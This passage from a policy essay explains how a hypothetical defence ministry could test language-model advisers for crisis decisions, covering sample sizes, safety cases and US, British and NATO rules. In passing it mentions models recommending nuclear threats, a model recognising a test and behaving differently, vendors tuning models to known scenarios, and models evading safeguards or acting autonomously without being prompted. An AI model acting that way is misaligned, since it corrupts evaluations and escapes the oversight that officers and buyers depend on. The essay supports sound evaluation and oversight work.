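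The results should cover each scenario separately, because a low average can hide a few situations in which the model always recommends a nuclear threat. A list of those situations is more useful to the staff than the average. Jensen and colleagues also recommend reporting refusals and failures, since a model that doesn't answer in a crisis is a problem. Both were rare in the benchmark, where even the worst model, GLM, failed to give a valid answer in just over 200 of its roughly 47,600 responses.

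All these steps test the model alone. To learn how officers use its advice, the ministry can give the same exercise to several teams and randomly choose which teams get the model. The officers should have used the model for some weeks beforehand, because any loss of expertise won't show up on the first day. ANU's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) warns that automation bias can make people less likely to use and maintain their own expertise.

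The ministry repeats the test after any change to the model, its instructions or its documents. Some scenarios should stay the same, so that the results are comparable, and some should be new, in case the vendor has adjusted the model to the old ones.

### How many responses the test needs

Suppose two vendors bid for Arland's contract, and their models' true nuclear-option rates are 8% and 23%, the lowest and highest in the benchmark. The ministry wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call the power of the test. It also accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models are really the same, which is the significance level. The number of responses it needs from each model is approximately

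n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. Here the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2507 / 0.0225, or about 87, and a slightly more exact version gives 91. The ministry therefore needs about 90 responses per model. Smaller differences take far more. To tell a rate of 10% from one of 13%, it would need nearly 1,800.

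The formula assumes that the responses are independent, but a model that recommends a nuclear threat in one run of a scenario is more likely to recommend it again in other runs of that scenario. Testers therefore multiply the number of responses by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

Krippendorff's alpha, which the benchmark uses to measure agreement between runs, is a rough guide to ρ. It was 0.66 for ERNIE and 0.57 for GLM, the models with the rates of 8% and 23%. With ρ at 0.6, the requirements per model are:

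| Runs per scenario | Responses needed | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 306 | 62 |
| 10 | 576 | 58 |
| 20 | 1,116 | 56 |

Going from five runs of each scenario to twenty nearly quadruples the number of responses but reduces the number of scenarios needed by only six. The ministry needs at least 54 scenarios, however many times it runs each one. Ninety runs of one scenario would provide less information than two independent responses. Repeated runs are still necessary for measuring how consistent the advice is, but comparing vendors mostly requires more scenarios.

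These numbers are somewhat pessimistic, because giving both models the same scenarios makes the comparison more precise. A scenario that provokes nuclear threats from one model often provokes them from the other too, and that shared variation cancels out. But an old scenario with a different country or deadline does not count as a new one.

Finding rare recommendations takes more scenarios still, since even 300 independent responses without a nuclear strike are compatible with a rate of 1%.

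The exercise with officers will be far less precise. Even with 48 teams, the number Lamparth and colleagues had, and half of them using a model, the ministry could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as the share of teams choosing a blockade rising from 20% to nearly 60%. It would learn more from events that it can arrange in every session. For example, it could insert a false claim into the model's summary, or remove a neutral state's offer to mediate from it, and count how many teams notice.

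### What a safety case would add

A model can do well in all these tests and still be unsafe to use. Scale AI acknowledges that its recommended practices would not by themselves show that a model is ready to inform national-security decisions. Matlin's September 2026 position paper, *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues for a stricter standard, under which no wargame that uses language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case.

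A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Arland's might claim that one version of a model is acceptably safe for summarising reports on naval incidents, provided that two officers compare every summary with the originals. The test results and records of how well officers catch errors would each support part of this claim. The case would not cover advice on nuclear threats, which would need its own evidence. A safety case is auditable if somebody outside the project can check each step.

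Matlin is concerned with open-ended games, in which a model's text can determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. The paper identifies five failure modes. In a game about the strait, they might look like this:

- Decision laundering: officers who already want a blockade present it to the minister as the game's finding.
- Adjudication opacity: the model rules that Belmark backs down, and nobody can work out why.
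- Role collapse: the model playing Belmark starts to reason like an adviser to Arland.
- Escalation through adjudication: the model that describes each turn's events turns a warning shot into an attack, and the players respond to an attack.
- Failure of strategic imagination: no player ever thinks of asking a neutral state to mediate.

Decision laundering and failures of imagination can occur just as easily when a staff asks a model for advice outside a game. Testing the model alone will not catch decision laundering, because the officers cause it.

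Matlin accepts open-ended wargames only as stress tests, not as proof of safety, and thinks ordinary benchmarks cannot establish safety for such uses either.

Armed forces usually let wargames between people inform plans without a safety case, so requiring one for a model is a stricter standard. That standard is reasonable when one model both makes the moves and rates their success, since the same error can distort both. It is harder to justify when a model only drafts background material that people then check.

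Others would set a higher standard. Carnegie Council calls guarantees about a model's behaviour a bare minimum for military decision-making and adds that current methods cannot provide them. Lamparth and colleagues explain that mathematical methods for verifying an AI system's behaviour work only on much smaller systems. No current language model would meet this standard. A safety case requires less, because it can rely on restrictions and human checks around a model whose behaviour nobody can guarantee.

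But "acceptably safe" means little unless somebody sets the acceptable level of risk in advance. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have replaced established safety methods with vague alternatives, and that this lowers the threshold for military use. A vendor that writes its own safety case and chooses its own threshold could do the same. The ministry should therefore set the threshold before it sees any results.

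### What the rules require now

American law already requires the Pentagon to create a way of assessing AI models, but most of the work has yet to be done. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets US defence policy, calls for a team to oversee this work. The team must draw up a department-wide framework for developing and procuring AI, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

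The framework is due by June 2027 and must include performance standards and testing procedures, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The Pentagon then has until 2028 to assess its major AI systems, and the team disbands by 2030, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

Advisory tools should fall under this framework. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, the advocacy group ARI expects the section to cover both the models the department now uses and the evaluation of future ones. But much will depend on whether a planning assistant counts as a "major" system. The timetable is also slow by industry standards, since OpenAI replaced the model in Payne's tournament well within a year.

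A Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 is the closest thing to an existing rule about what a model writes. It carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI" and applies to the department's purchases of language models, so it covers advisory tools (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The order requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, avoid ideological bias and acknowledge uncertainty when information is incomplete or contradictory. Buyers must get enough information from the contractor to judge whether a model complies.

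The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty could help with the confident rationales seen in crisis simulations. Testers could give the model contradictory reports about the detained ship and count how often its summary mentions the contradiction. But the memo relies on vendors' documents and does not call for tests of crisis advice. It lets each part of the department adapt the contract templates to the risk of a purchase, so an office that wanted such tests could try to add them to the contract.

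Other American rules concern security or a model's origin. Section 1513 of the 2026 act requires a cybersecurity framework for the Pentagon's AI, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing. Such testing protects data and systems but does not assess the quality of the model's advice.

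Section 1532 bans systems from DeepSeek and from countries such as China, with some exceptions. In the benchmark, a model's country of origin predicted its behaviour poorly. DeepSeek and GLM, the two most escalatory models, are Chinese, but so is ERNIE, the least escalatory.

Intelligence agencies face a more direct duty to test. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* reports that they must track and evaluate the performance, safety and trustworthiness of the AI they buy or build, and develop testing standards for widely available models such as ChatGPT. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* notes that the rule on widely available models covers only the intelligence community. A planner in a military command might therefore use a model that has not gone through the tests applied to an intelligence analyst's model.

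The Pentagon's best-known AI rule, Directive 3000.09, requires rigorous and realistic testing only for weapon systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. Its 2023 text excludes systems that are not weapons, such as a model that drafts options for a commander. LawAI lists a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons among the main AI provisions of the 2026 act, but that policy does not cover advisory tools either.

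Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons is weak, because often the only difference is a human in the loop, who is likely to suffer from automation bias. Khlaaf argues that a model too unreliable for an autonomous weapon is also too unreliable for decision support. The argument is more persuasive for targeting than for slower decisions, but in both cases it supports testing the officers together with the model.

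For nuclear decisions, Section 1638 of the 2025 act separately calls for keeping a human in the loop, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. A human can be in the loop even if no one has tested the model used to brief them.

Britain's main policy on military AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), is broader than the American directive because it covers AI throughout the defence ministry, not only in weapons. British defence contractors also have long experience with safety cases, which Defence Standard 00-56 requires for military systems. Applying that practice to a language model would mean treating a misleading memo as a hazard, like a faulty fuse.

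NATO's 2021 principles for responsible AI call for testing AI systems within well-defined uses throughout their lives, but member states write their own purchasing rules. In *From Strategy to Code*, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre reports assessing how well AI models judge moves, assist players, run factions and generate scenarios in a wargame. The results are meant to guide the centre's own use of AI and do not bind buyers.

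The American rules may soon change again. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes the US position on military AI as shifting rapidly. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 act. A subcommittee text from the House Armed Services Committee includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly.

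A separate Senate bill by Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, these companies would have to disclose their models' past evasions of safeguards, unprompted autonomous actions and other "concerning" behaviour, and report new problems within seven days of finding them material. The bill would not require a test before purchase, but buyers could use the reports to decide when to test a model again.

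### Grading without an answer key

Most crisis questions have no agreed answer, so testers can't simply mark a model's advice right or wrong. They can still check whether the advice changes when the same options are listed in a different order, which it shouldn't. They can also check whether a model's summary of forty reports leaves out a reported offer to mediate or invents facts.

To judge the advice itself, the ministry needs an outside comparison. League and Dawson suggest human players, historical cases and games that have a mathematically best solution. Each has drawbacks. Models may recite history instead of reasoning about it, and a solvable game is far simpler than a crisis.

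Human experts are probably the most useful comparison for a ministry buying a model. Because experts disagree, Jensen and colleagues would have needed answers from a wide range of them, so they did not collect any. But disagreement is informative too. If twenty officers all reject a blockade that the model recommends, the ministry should find out why before it buys the product. If the officers split evenly, it has little reason to mark the model down for choosing either side. The ministry would also have to decide how consistent a model has to be, since Jensen and colleagues do not say.

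### Vendors, secrecy and delay

Four of the benchmark's seven authors work at Scale AI, the contractor for the Pentagon's Thunderforge planning project. The company stands to gain if buyers demand tests and its own products pass them. Meta, which bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, makes Llama, one of the eight models in the benchmark.

Nothing in the results suggests that the company slanted them, and the company warns readers not to treat them as a ranking. Companies like Scale AI also know more about testing models than most ministries do, so excluding them would mean losing useful expertise. The researchers reduced the risk of bias by publishing their scenarios, prompts and responses, so anyone can check the analysis. A vendor can reasonably help to design a method, but it should not choose the scenarios or set the passing mark for its own product.

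Publishing test questions creates a different problem, because developers can train new models on them, deliberately or by accident. The ministry therefore needs some scenarios that no vendor has seen. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a partly similar approach by the US standards agency, whose platform grades models on exclusive data in selected areas. A model may still recognise a private scenario as a test and behave differently, but files from past staff exercises would look more like ordinary work than invented countries named after colours. After the purchase, the ministry could also include test questions among the staff's daily queries to the model.

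Testing takes time and money, and a slow test can keep a worse model in service. When Anthropic reran a cybersecurity incident, its newer models took severely harmful actions less often than the older one. A ministry that took a year to approve each update might have kept using the more harmful model in the meantime.

Most of the delay comes from writing sixty good scenarios and finding dozens of teams of officers, which can take months. But the scenarios are reusable, and a model can answer all of them five times within hours. Arland could therefore repeat the model-only tests after every update and save the exercises with officers for a change of model or a new use.
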